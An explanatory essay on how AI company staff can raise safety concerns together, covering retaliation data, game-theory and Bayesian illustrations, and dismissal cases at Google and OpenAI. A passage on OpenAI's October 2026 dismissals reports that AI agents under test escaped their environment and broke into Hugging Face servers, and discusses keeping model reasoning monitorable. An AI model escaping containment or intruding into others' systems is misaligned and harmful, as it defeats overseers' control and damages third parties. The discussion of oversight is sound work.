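# Collective channels for raising safety concerns inside AI companies

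## Why a lone objector is exposed and how acting together could help

Artificial intelligence companies depend on their own staff to notice when a system is dangerous or a safety commitment has lapsed. Employees see the test results, shortcuts and arguments that precede a model's sale, while outsiders mostly encounter the model only afterwards. This is especially true at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger at work, inside or outside the organisation. Retaliation is any harm that person may suffer for raising the concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. A collective channel is a way for several staff, or someone acting for them, to raise a concern together.

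Collective channels come in four main kinds. An employee letter is a written demand or warning that a group of staff sign, by name or anonymously. A union bargains with the employer on behalf of a defined group of staff. A joint safety committee is a standing body in which representatives of workers and management review hazards. An ombudsperson is a confidential and independent person who helps staff raise concerns but does not rule on them. This counts as a collective channel because an ombudsperson can take the worries of several people to management without naming any of them.

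A channel may protect the people who use it, so that they keep their jobs, pay and standing. It may give them credibility, so that managers believe the hazard is real. Or it may give them power over the decision, so that the company changes course. A channel often provides one of these without the others. Two hundred people can sign a letter without being punished and still change nothing. Lone whistleblowers can also get results, even when they are ruined in the process. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group founded in Berlin to support whistleblowers, reviewed six named cases in AI and technology and found some change at the company in every one. Shane Jones, for instance, warned that Microsoft's image generator Copilot Designer could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. These six cases are a poor guide to the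 rest, because people whose objections go nowhere seldom become publicly known.

### What staff at AI companies stand to lose

Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that most OpenAI staff work on these terms and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. Staff at such companies receive much of their pay as equity that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over several years, and they forfeit the unvested part if they leave early. OpenAI once required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a contract term that forbids criticism of the employer) to keep even their vested equity. The company has since removed that policy, according to The Information.

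Equity also changes how colleagues see an objection. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of whether companies follow their own safety rules, points out that a model's release, or a rise in the company's market value, can act as a collective reward. Someone who argues for delay is therefore arguing against the financial interests of the colleagues whose support they would need. The same paper notes that employees with confidentiality agreements may fear that sharing information with outside reviewers would breach their contracts. Besides the legal risk, an objector has trouble proving the warning, because the test results that would support it belong to the company and without them an outsider has only the objector's word.

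Much of what worries AI staff is legal. A developer may be able to shorten an evaluation, or release a model over its researchers' objections, without breaking any statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group on frontier models wrote for the state, defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing. It adds that these protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) on a draft of that report recommended wording, already common in other whistleblower laws, that covers dangerous conduct even when it is legal. Statutes differ in how much of this conduct they cover. Employees who must first work out whether a reckless decision is also unlawful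 have a good reason to say nothing.

Anonymity is the usual protection for a lone objector, but it offers little in a small team, where the content of a report can identify its author. If only eight people know that a test failed, an anonymous report of the failure leaves eight suspects, and fewer once a manager remembers who objected in the meeting.

### How often retaliation follows a report

Nobody has good figures for AI companies, so this section relies on general evidence, including a much-cited figure on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) assembled 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, screened out those that looked frivolous, and read roughly 800 news items per case to find who had first set the exposure in motion. Of the frauds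 that came to light through someone other than the company's management or board, employees exposed 17%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, 7%.

In 14 of the 17 fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person lost the job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly altered responsibilities. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved through five towns in the next ten years. He also collected $70 million, because US law gives people who reveal fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. That reward seems to matter, since employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the government is a big customer, and 14% elsewhere. Someone who warned about a hazard that had not yet cost the government any money would receive no such share.

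The 82% figure comes only from alleged frauds that became public and ended in serious litigation, so it doesn't give the chance that an employee who speaks up will suffer for it. If an accountant raised a problem and the finance director fixed it the same week, the case never entered the data, and leaving out such cases pushes the figure up. Dyck and colleagues stress a bias in the other direction. Their whistleblowers had weighed the consequences and decided to come forward anyway, so those who kept quiet may well have expected worse. There was a wrongful-dismissal suit in 29% of the identified cases, and it is often unclear whether the company dismissed someone for speaking or the person spoke because of the dismissal.

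The study's headline figure leaves out ten cases in which the employees stayed unnamed, and these are the most interesting part of the study for collective channels. Six of the ten describe more than one person: unionised maintenance workers at America West, a union action at Union Pacific, doctors at PhyCor, accounting staff at Cendant and at Footstar, and a set of executives at Allegheny Energy. The study lists the consequences as unknown in all six. These people may have escaped retaliation because they acted together or because nobody learned their names, or they may not have escaped it.

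Surveys reach far more people and find a lower but still high rate of retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 65% had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it perceived retaliation afterwards. The perceived retaliation rate ranged from 30% in Brazil to 74% in India. In the United States it was 53%, down from 71% in 2020. The most commonly perceived form of retaliation was exclusion, which, unlike a dismissal, produces no letter that an employee could take to a lawyer.

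The survey used an online panel of people working at least 20 hours a week, so it missed anyone who had lost a job for reporting and not found another. The figure also covers only people who chose to report, and it depends on their own judgement of why a manager became cold towards them. It counts reports of 26 types of misconduct, many of them presumably very different from a dispute over releasing a powerful model. The survey does not compare people who reported alone with people who reported together.

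Still, the two sources make silence look like a reasonable choice for many employees, and another survey suggests that fear is only part of the explanation. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Ethics at Work 2024* (2024) covered more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries. Among those who knew of misconduct and did not speak up, 34% feared for their jobs, and the same share thought that no corrective action would follow. A channel that only protects people who speak up gives the second group little reason to use it.

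### When a group is too costly to punish

The case for safety in numbers is easiest to examine with a small model. The figures in it are invented, purely as an illustration. A firm would gain an amount *B* from silencing a group of objectors, say because a product then ships on time. It pays *k* for each person it loses in doing so: the cost of recruitment, the unfinished work, the benefit to whichever rival hires them. If the group has *n* members and the firm must dismiss them all to silence them, it retaliates only if

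*n* × *k* < *B*.

Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the firm (*B*) and dismissing each objector costs it $2 million (*k*). Dismissing a lone objector leaves the firm $8 million better off. With four objectors it is still $2 million ahead, with five it breaks even, and with six or more it loses money. Group size alone explains the difference, with no change in the firm's character. The threshold depends heavily on *B*, however. If silence is worth $100 million, which is plausible for a major product launch, the group needs more than fifty members to make dismissal unprofitable.

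Six worried employees are safe only if all six sign, and each has to decide without being sure of the others. Suppose that twenty people share the concern, that each would lose $1 million in unvested equity if the firm punished them, and that each values the clear conscience from having signed a successful letter at $50,000. If nobody else is going to sign, anyone who signs is certain to be punished, so nobody signs. If fifteen people have signed, the letter is far past the threshold. A signer who withdrew would be no safer and would lose the $50,000, so the fifteen stay, and the other five have reason to join. Nobody signing and everybody signing are both stable outcomes, so the same twenty people could end up in either.

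Doubt about whether enough colleagues will sign makes employees more likely to stay silent. An employee who puts the chance of at least five others signing at *p* has an expected gain of *p* × $50,000 and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $1 million, so signing is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 95%. Even someone who thinks it 90% likely that enough colleagues will sign would do better not to sign, and 90% is probably too optimistic because those colleagues can make the same calculation.

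Game theorists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and must each decide alone whether to try for it or settle for a hare. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) applies the idea to people who hold damaging information and are afraid to be the first to reveal it. It focuses on sexual harassment but extends the argument to whistleblowing. It proposes an escrow, in which a trusted intermediary holds each complaint and forwards it only once a set number of matching complaints about the same person have arrived. A letter can work the same way by using conditional signatures, which are revealed only once a set number of others have signed.

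In the illustration, a conditional signature with a threshold of six removes the loss from signing, because names are released only once the group is too large to punish. An employee no longer needs to be 95% sure that the others will join, since any chance of success makes signing worthwhile. This holds only if the intermediary keeps failed attempts secret. For someone who thinks the letter has an even chance of reaching its threshold, staying silent is again the rational choice if failed attempts leak to management more than one time in twenty, because the expected loss from signing then outweighs the expected gain.

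Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where some professors harass up to four students and only 10% of victims would complain directly. Adding an escrow raised the chance that a harasser would face investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, but nearly three-quarters of the complaints in escrow were never released because no matching complaint arrived. Raising the trigger from two complaints to three left 97% unreleased and slightly reduced investigations, so Ayres and Unkovic prefer a trigger of two. If 70% of victims would have complained directly without an escrow, adding one did slight harm because it diverted some complaints that would otherwise have gone straight to the authorities. The inputs came from informally asking professors and students, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

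That preference for a low trigger conflicts with the group-size model, in which two people are still easy to punish. The conflict is milder for an employee letter than for harassment complaints. Victims of one harasser often don't know the others exist, whereas engineers who share a worry about a model can usually find each other, and they all sign the same text, so nobody has to judge whether two complaints match. A threshold of six, or even fifty, is therefore more feasible than the simulation implies. But raising the threshold still makes the letter less likely to appear, even though it protects the signers better if it does.

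The model's weakest assumption is that the firm must punish everyone or no one. Suppose it can identify the two people who drafted the letter and persuaded the others to sign. Dismissing those two costs $4 million, and if the remaining signers then fall silent, the firm collects the full $10 million. The organisers' protection depends on how many people the firm expects to lose by dismissing them, not on how many signed. If four colleagues would resign in response, the cost rises to $12 million and the dismissals are no longer profitable. They remain profitable if the colleagues would be upset but stay.

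In *Weaving Privacy and Power*, Kapoor, Sun and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 US tech workers who had organised petitions, walkouts or union drives at workplaces without a union. They contrast the whistleblower, who bears the risks alone, with collective action, which spreads them. But the interviewees found that numbers protected them only while the group appeared united to management. Retaliation and conflict with co-workers were among the risks they met most often. They also worried about leaks, and kept their planning off company-owned devices and accounts where they could. All the interviewees were organisers, whom a firm would single out first, so someone who only signs a petition may run a much smaller risk.

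Retaliation can also cost the firm little. In the model, the firm loses *k* for each person who leaves, but an employer can keep someone in post and stop inviting them to meetings. Ayres and Unkovic mention "freeway therapy", a former Los Angeles Police Department practice of transferring officers who had reported misconduct to stations far from home. An AI company that moves a critic to a dull project may lose some of that person's output, but far less than $2 million. Acting together protects employees less against this kind of treatment, and exclusion was the form of retaliation that employees in the large survey perceived most often.

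### What several reports are worth as evidence

Having more people report a concern can also make it more believable, even to a manager with no wish to punish anyone. In a second invented example, a manager initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a particular dangerous flaw. An employee then reports the flaw, and employees are three times as likely to make such a report if the flaw is real as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 3). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio, so odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. Each further report multiplies the odds by 3 again, provided it is independent of the others.

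| Independent reports | Odds that the flaw is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |

A lone objector can be right, honest and competent, and a reasonable manager may still think the flaw probably doesn't exist. If four such people each found the flaw separately, the manager would have good reason to think it probably does.

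Additional reports make it more likely that the flaw is real only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose the second, third and fourth employees have looked at nothing themselves and are repeating what the first one told them. They would do so whether or not the flaw was real, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 14%. In practice, most cases fall between full independence and pure copying. Four researchers who each read the same faulty log have made one observation between them, however carefully they read it. Ayres and Unkovic claim a further advantage for escrows here, because people who file without knowing whether anyone else has filed cannot be copying, so the similarity of their accounts is itself evidence.

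The employee letter does less well by this standard. Its signers agree on a common text, often after much persuasion, so a hundred signatures may contain no more independent observation than three or four separate memos. But that many signatures also make the group harder to punish. Asking people separately what they saw is the best way to gather evidence, but it conflicts with the best way to protect them, which is to have them all sign one document. Staff can do both if they write down their separate accounts before they start work on the letter. An ombudsperson or a committee can also collect separate accounts before the witnesses have compared notes.

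Managers may release a product even when they believe it has a serious flaw. Suppose delay would cost the firm $10 million and the flaw, if real, would do $100 million of damage. If the firm bears all the damage, delay is worthwhile once the probability of the flaw passes 10%, and a single report is already enough. If $95 million of the damage would fall on other people, the firm would lose only $5 million, so a purely self-interested management would go ahead even if it were certain of the flaw, and more corroboration would not help. A law or an angry customer might change the decision, and so might the staff. If six people would resign over the release, their departure would add $12 million to the cost of going ahead, which is more than the delay costs. But the managers have to believe that the six would leave, and people with a million dollars each in unvested equity may find it hard to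 convince them.

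## Staff who objected alone or in small groups at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known dismissals of AI staff who had raised concerns involved one person or a few people. In each case the employer gave a reason other than the concern, most often that the person had broken a confidentiality rule. Some of those reasons may well be true, but even a true reason may not explain why the company looked for one.

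### Google's ethics researchers, 2020 and 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics research team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Gebru had her manager's approval before executives blocked publication. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google refused them. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, telling colleagues to stop putting effort into diversity work that she thought changed nothing. In early December 2020, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

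Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google also says the paper ignored relevant research and that her message to colleagues was not what it expected of a manager. Neither side disputes that executives wanted the paper withdrawn, that she set conditions, or that Google chose the day she left.

AIWI credits the case with an open letter that drew 7,000 signatures, a formal inquiry from Congress and structural changes to Google's work on AI ethics. All of this came after Gebru had left Google, and signatures collected after a dismissal can only make the next dismissal harder.

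Margaret Mitchell openly criticised Google's treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru, and reportedly used an automated script to search her own work messages for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru. After her criticism, Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her the following month. It said that she had repeatedly violated its code of conduct and security policies, and had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Gathering evidence for a complaint from an employer's systems can itself be grounds for dismissal.

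### Two dismissals at OpenAI, 2024 and 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. He has said he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, and shared it with board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) relates his account that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Both sides accept that he took a concern to the board and sent a document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether the document was confidential and whether the memo had anything to do with his dismissal.

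In a case that involved no leak, Ryan Beiermeister, whom Tech Brew (2026) describes as a safety executive, opposed OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. According to the radio station KFGO, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on grounds of sex, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". Little else about the case is public. An employer that investigates a discrimination complaint should keep the details private to protect both the person who complained and the person accused, but this also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a dismissal was fair or the stated reason was a pretext.

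### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

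Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the research group Apollo Research, worked on the investigation and on tests of whether models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the Pacing the Frontier statement later popularized.

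Their main concern was monitorability. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs that the model is planning something harmful. This check stops working if developers adopt designs that put less of the reasoning into readable text. According to Free Press Journal's account of a Wall Street Journal report, the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. Balesni was also trying to get several companies to commit to this together, since a company that did so alone might fall behind.

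On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model, which reportedly used a design that improved performance and made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and began looking for the source. That month its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Greenblatt.

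Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side, because a leaker would want them, but so would someone who cares about privacy or fears retaliation. An innocent employee whose messages have disappeared has also lost the best proof of what they did not send. The tech workers whom Kapoor and colleagues interviewed kept their planning off company devices, but that does little for someone whose employer asks to see their personal phone. OpenAI also had other ways to trace leaks. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that the security team had given a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare leaked news articles with internal material and work out which employees had seen the information.

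#### What the three say they did

On 8 October, a week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for The Information's article and argued that they had no motive, because it had undermined their work on industry-wide limits. They also denied telling the press about their dismissals.

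According to the letter, Korbak had been talking to METR during an unprecedented investigation, while OpenAI was still working out its rules for it. The three maintain that he made every effort to follow the policies as they stood. The letter also says that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

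Wang's case, which did not involve outside groups, began when an executive gave her access to an email account so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages arrived in her own inbox, with nothing to show which account they belonged to. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to end the access.

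These accounts broadly match the reasons the three say OpenAI gave them. Korbak, quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), said he was told in a meeting, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni has said OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

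Rumours also circulated inside OpenAI that the three had shared a memo meant for the board. They wrote that the company never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

#### OpenAI's reply

In its first public statement, on 1 October, the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and had broken the trust its work depends on. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the allegation first reported was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

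OpenAI answered the letter within hours. It stood by the dismissals and wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as finding "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and it praised the three for their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. It described to Forlini a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

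Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated the three and dismissed them around 1 October, and that their jobs involved contact with outside safety groups. Wang does not deny opening an executive's email, and Balesni does not deny sharing materials. The dispute over Balesni is therefore partly about whether the materials were still confidential after his edits, much as it was with Aschenbrenner's document. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the three say that the company was still writing them and that the conduct in question had been normal a month earlier. Publishing the policies with their dates would help settle this disagreement.

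OpenAI did not dismiss the three employees for a joint act, although they are usually discussed as a group. They had not signed a common warning beforehand, and they report different reasons for their dismissals. They wrote a letter together only when they no longer had jobs to protect. The letter let them answer rumours and support one another's accounts, though each has first-hand knowledge of only their own case.

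#### What followed

The letter makes three recommendations and contains no request for reinstatement. The first is that OpenAI keep its promise to place independent auditors inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had committed on 12 September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to back out. The second is that companies preserve monitorability by not going ahead with developments that make a model's reasoning harder to read, for as long as they rely on reading it for safety. The third is that OpenAI publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out how employees may work with external safety organisations.

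OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It agreed that the whole industry, itself included, needed to commit to keeping advanced models monitorable. Neither answer is good evidence that the letter changed anything, because the promise on auditors was already public and the company's leaders had already spoken in favour of monitorability. On the third recommendation, OpenAI said that it does not punish people for raising concerns. That does not settle what employees may tell an outside group, and the three were accused of breaking the rule on such disclosures.

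No public reply from the three oversight bodies is known. According to Forlini, the dismissals caused continuing argument inside the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's communication about them had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, but they had already left and were contesting their own dismissals. Wang urged the remaining staff to take a stand and warned that otherwise she and her colleagues would not be the last.

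The most substantial outside response was a letter to Altman on 29 October from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. They asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, though a letter of this kind cannot compel an answer. Constantin reports that they wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place, and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

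The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

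On 29 October, the date of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that it had replayed the incident with new monitoring systems, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is easier than detecting a live breach because the people who build the monitors already know what went wrong, but the result still suggests that the two employees had identified a gap the company could have narrowed. Nothing in the lawmakers' account indicates that OpenAI punished them. They used an internal route, backed each other up and, on the available evidence, were right, but they had no power over the schedule.

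### Leaving by choice

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a rapid response in Congress. Lawmakers also took up the OpenAI dismissals, but four weeks later, and part of their letter had to address whether the three researchers had done anything wrong. Resigning gives the company less opportunity to turn a dispute about safety into one about conduct. It also lets the employee choose the timing and take legal advice before anyone at the company knows there is a dispute.

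Other resignations have had mixed results. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google for an internal explanation of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China. He then resigned and campaigned against the project, and AIWI judges that he contributed to its end. In the week that Beiermeister's dismissal became public, a researcher left OpenAI after two years over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and wrote in The New York Times that the adverts could be used to manipulate users. KFGO treated the two OpenAI departures and an engineer's post about job losses as one story, so the timing probably helped each get attention.

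Employees who leave can no longer see new test results or object in the meeting where the company decides on a release, and the field moves so fast that what they know goes out of date within months. Each resignation over safety also leaves former colleagues with one fewer potential signatory for the next internal letter. If the people most willing to object are also the first to leave, dissent inside a company may decline without the company doing anything.

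### The review of six named cases

AIWI's review is the closest thing to a systematic study of such people in AI. It covers six people, including Gebru, Poulson and Shane Jones of Microsoft. The other three are Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook documents about harm from the company's products, Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement agreement and risked about $2 million in equity.

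All six tried internal channels before going outside the company. Half are known to have had legal support, which AIWI thinks is an undercount because people do not always disclose it. Three later founded organisations that work on AI accountability. Jones still works for the company he criticised. Krupski reported surveillance and sanctions at work, brought two legal cases and won both, but he received about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

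The finding that some change followed at the company in every case has other limitations besides the bias towards objections that became public. AIWI looked at more than 70 cases and published 22: the six named ones and 16 in which people spoke anonymously to journalists. It relied on public sources and asked the whistleblowers for comments, but did not contact any of the companies. The six named people worked on quite different problems, and only Kokotajlo came from a company whose main business is developing frontier models.

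Legislation followed the actions of both Haugen and Kokotajlo, but it is harder to show that they caused it. AIWI says that Haugen's testimony directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act. The European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, almost a year before she went public, so at most she influenced its final form and how quickly it passed. The review is more careful about Kokotajlo, describing the direct link between his actions and later legislation as unknown.

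Of the 16 anonymous cases, which run from March 2025 to February 2026, six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In one OpenAI case, insiders told journalists that the company had cut the safety evaluation of its flagship models from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI infers that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces named disclosure. That may be right, but a search for recent anonymous stories will naturally find more cases than a search for people who have had years to decide whether to give their names.

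### Why motive is hard to prove

An employee claiming retaliation has to show that raising a concern contributed to their dismissal, not just that it came first. The employer usually has another reason ready, and courts commonly ask whether it would have dismissed the person anyway. That question is hypothetical, and the company holds most of the evidence on it. Where staff work at will, the employer may not have to put any reason in writing. Korbak's account, in which an explanation was given only aloud, shows how little evidence a dismissed employee may have.

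Even when a dismissed employee did break a rule, their criticism of the company may still have led to the dismissal. In a hypothetical company, 100 employees criticise its safety practices and 100 do not. In each group, 30 people have broken a rule on sensitive information at some point. The company examines the critics closely and catches 80% of the rule-breakers among them, while its routine checks on the others catch 10%. If it dismisses everyone it catches, 24 critics and three other employees lose their jobs. All 24 critics broke a rule, but routine checks would have caught only three of them, so the other 21 lose their jobs because the company examined critics more closely.

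The company might still have an innocent explanation for that scrutiny. If it were looking for the source of a leak about how readable a model's reasoning is, it would sensibly start with people who knew about the subject and regularly talked to outsiders. At OpenAI, those were largely the safety researchers who had been arguing about it. The company would suspect the same people whether it wanted to find a leaker or remove its critics, and it could have both motives at once.

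It would help to know why the investigation began, how OpenAI chose whom to question, and how it treated people who broke the same rule but had never criticised anything. If one of them had only been warned for sending a similar document to a friend at another company, that would be strong evidence for Balesni, while several dismissals for the same thing would be strong evidence for OpenAI. None of this information is public. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose some of it, but a person would have to sue before knowing whether it helped their case.

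### Why the known cases give no retaliation rate

These cases don't show whether people who object usually lose their jobs, because nobody outside the companies knows how many people have raised concerns. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until that week they could raise concerns and disagree openly at OpenAI, which suggests that many objections there had gone unpunished.

The three dismissals could imply a very low or a very high risk of retaliation, depending on how many people objected and how often. If 100 safety staff had each raised one concern a month for a year, there would have been one dismissal for every 400 concerns. If only ten people had ever pressed an objection hard enough to trouble an executive, 30% of them would have lost their jobs. Both figures assume that the dismissals were retaliation. If OpenAI's account is correct, none of the three should be counted.

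The count also misses problems that companies fixed quickly, as did the fraud data of Dyck and colleagues, and cases that ended in a settlement the employee may have to keep quiet about. A usable rate would require companies to log every concern and follow the person who raised it for a year or two, recording their pay, promotion and departure alongside those of similar colleagues who had stayed silent.

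## Google staff protests from 2018 to 2024 and what US labour law protected

Google employees repeatedly protested together between 2018 and 2024, sometimes in their thousands. Their first big protest led Google to change a decision within three months, and no dismissals are known to have followed. After the last, Google fired about fifty employees and kept the contract the protesters opposed. US labour law explains only part of the difference.

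### The letter against Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats this as the most prominent case in a wave of organising at technology companies that year.

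Google also published AI Principles in June, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. In October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Its reasons included the principles and its lack of some government certifications the work required.

The letter had asked Google to cancel Maven and promise never to build technology for war. Google let the contract run to its end and said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Giving up Maven also cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first. In the group-size model, a firm has least reason to retaliate when *B* is small and *n* is very large, as they were here.

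In August 2018 employees circulated another letter, this time against Project Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China. Belfield quotes an anonymous message in which two of them called opposing one dubious project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Staff had to discover each project, usually from a leak, and then organise from scratch.

### The walkout and its organisers

On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google's offices around the world. The New York Times had reported that Google paid a departing executive $90 million after finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. He denied the accusation. The organisers' demands included an employee representative on the company's board and an end to forced arbitration, a contract term that sends employees' disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

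Google dropped forced arbitration for sexual harassment and assault claims within a week of the walkout, and for all other employee disputes the following March. Contractors had also walked out, but the change did not extend to the agencies that employed them. Google also did not put an employee on its board, which was the only demand that would have given staff a say in later decisions.

In April 2019 two of the walkout's best-known organisers told colleagues that Google had retaliated against them. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said her managers told her she would be demoted and reversed the decision only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group, said Google would let her stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating against either woman, and both left within months. If their accounts are right, the size of the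 walkout did not protect them from retaliation.

Google also tried to narrow the law that had protected the walkout. Its staff had organised largely by company email. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law, had allowed this in its 2014 *Purple Communications* ruling. Google filed its second brief against that ruling a few weeks after the walkout, according to OnLabor's *Google to NLRB Shut Down Employee Email Access*. The board overturned the ruling in December 2019, in a case about a different employer.

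### The dismissals of 2019 and the case that followed

In September 2019, Google reached a settlement with the labour board over workers' speech, covering complaints from two employees (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). On 25 November the company dismissed four software engineers: Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke, Sophie Waldman and Laurence Berland. It told staff that the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of data security policies (Fortune, 2019). The engineers said Google had dismissed them for organising against its work with US Customs and Border Protection.

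Rivers, Duke and Waldman had found internal documents suggesting that Google meant to sell its services to the border agency. Berland had signed up for alerts about changes to certain colleagues' calendars. Eidelson (2021) reported in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* that Berland later testified he wanted to know an anti-union consulting firm's role in the company's censorship of internal criticism. In December Google also dismissed Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser pop-up that appeared when colleagues visited the consulting firm's website and reminded them of their right to protest.

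Nobody seriously disputes that these people looked at the documents and calendars or wrote the code. As with OpenAI's dismissals, the argument is over whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same things but had not been organising. Duke said Google was enforcing an apparently neutral policy against people it disliked.

In December 2020 the labour board's prosecutors issued a complaint over two of the five, Berland and Spiers. They had dropped the other three workers' claims because, according to the workers' lawyer, they did not think the law covered opposition to immigration work. After President Biden replaced the board's general counsel, who directs its prosecutors, the agency revived those claims, although neither the statute nor the facts had changed.

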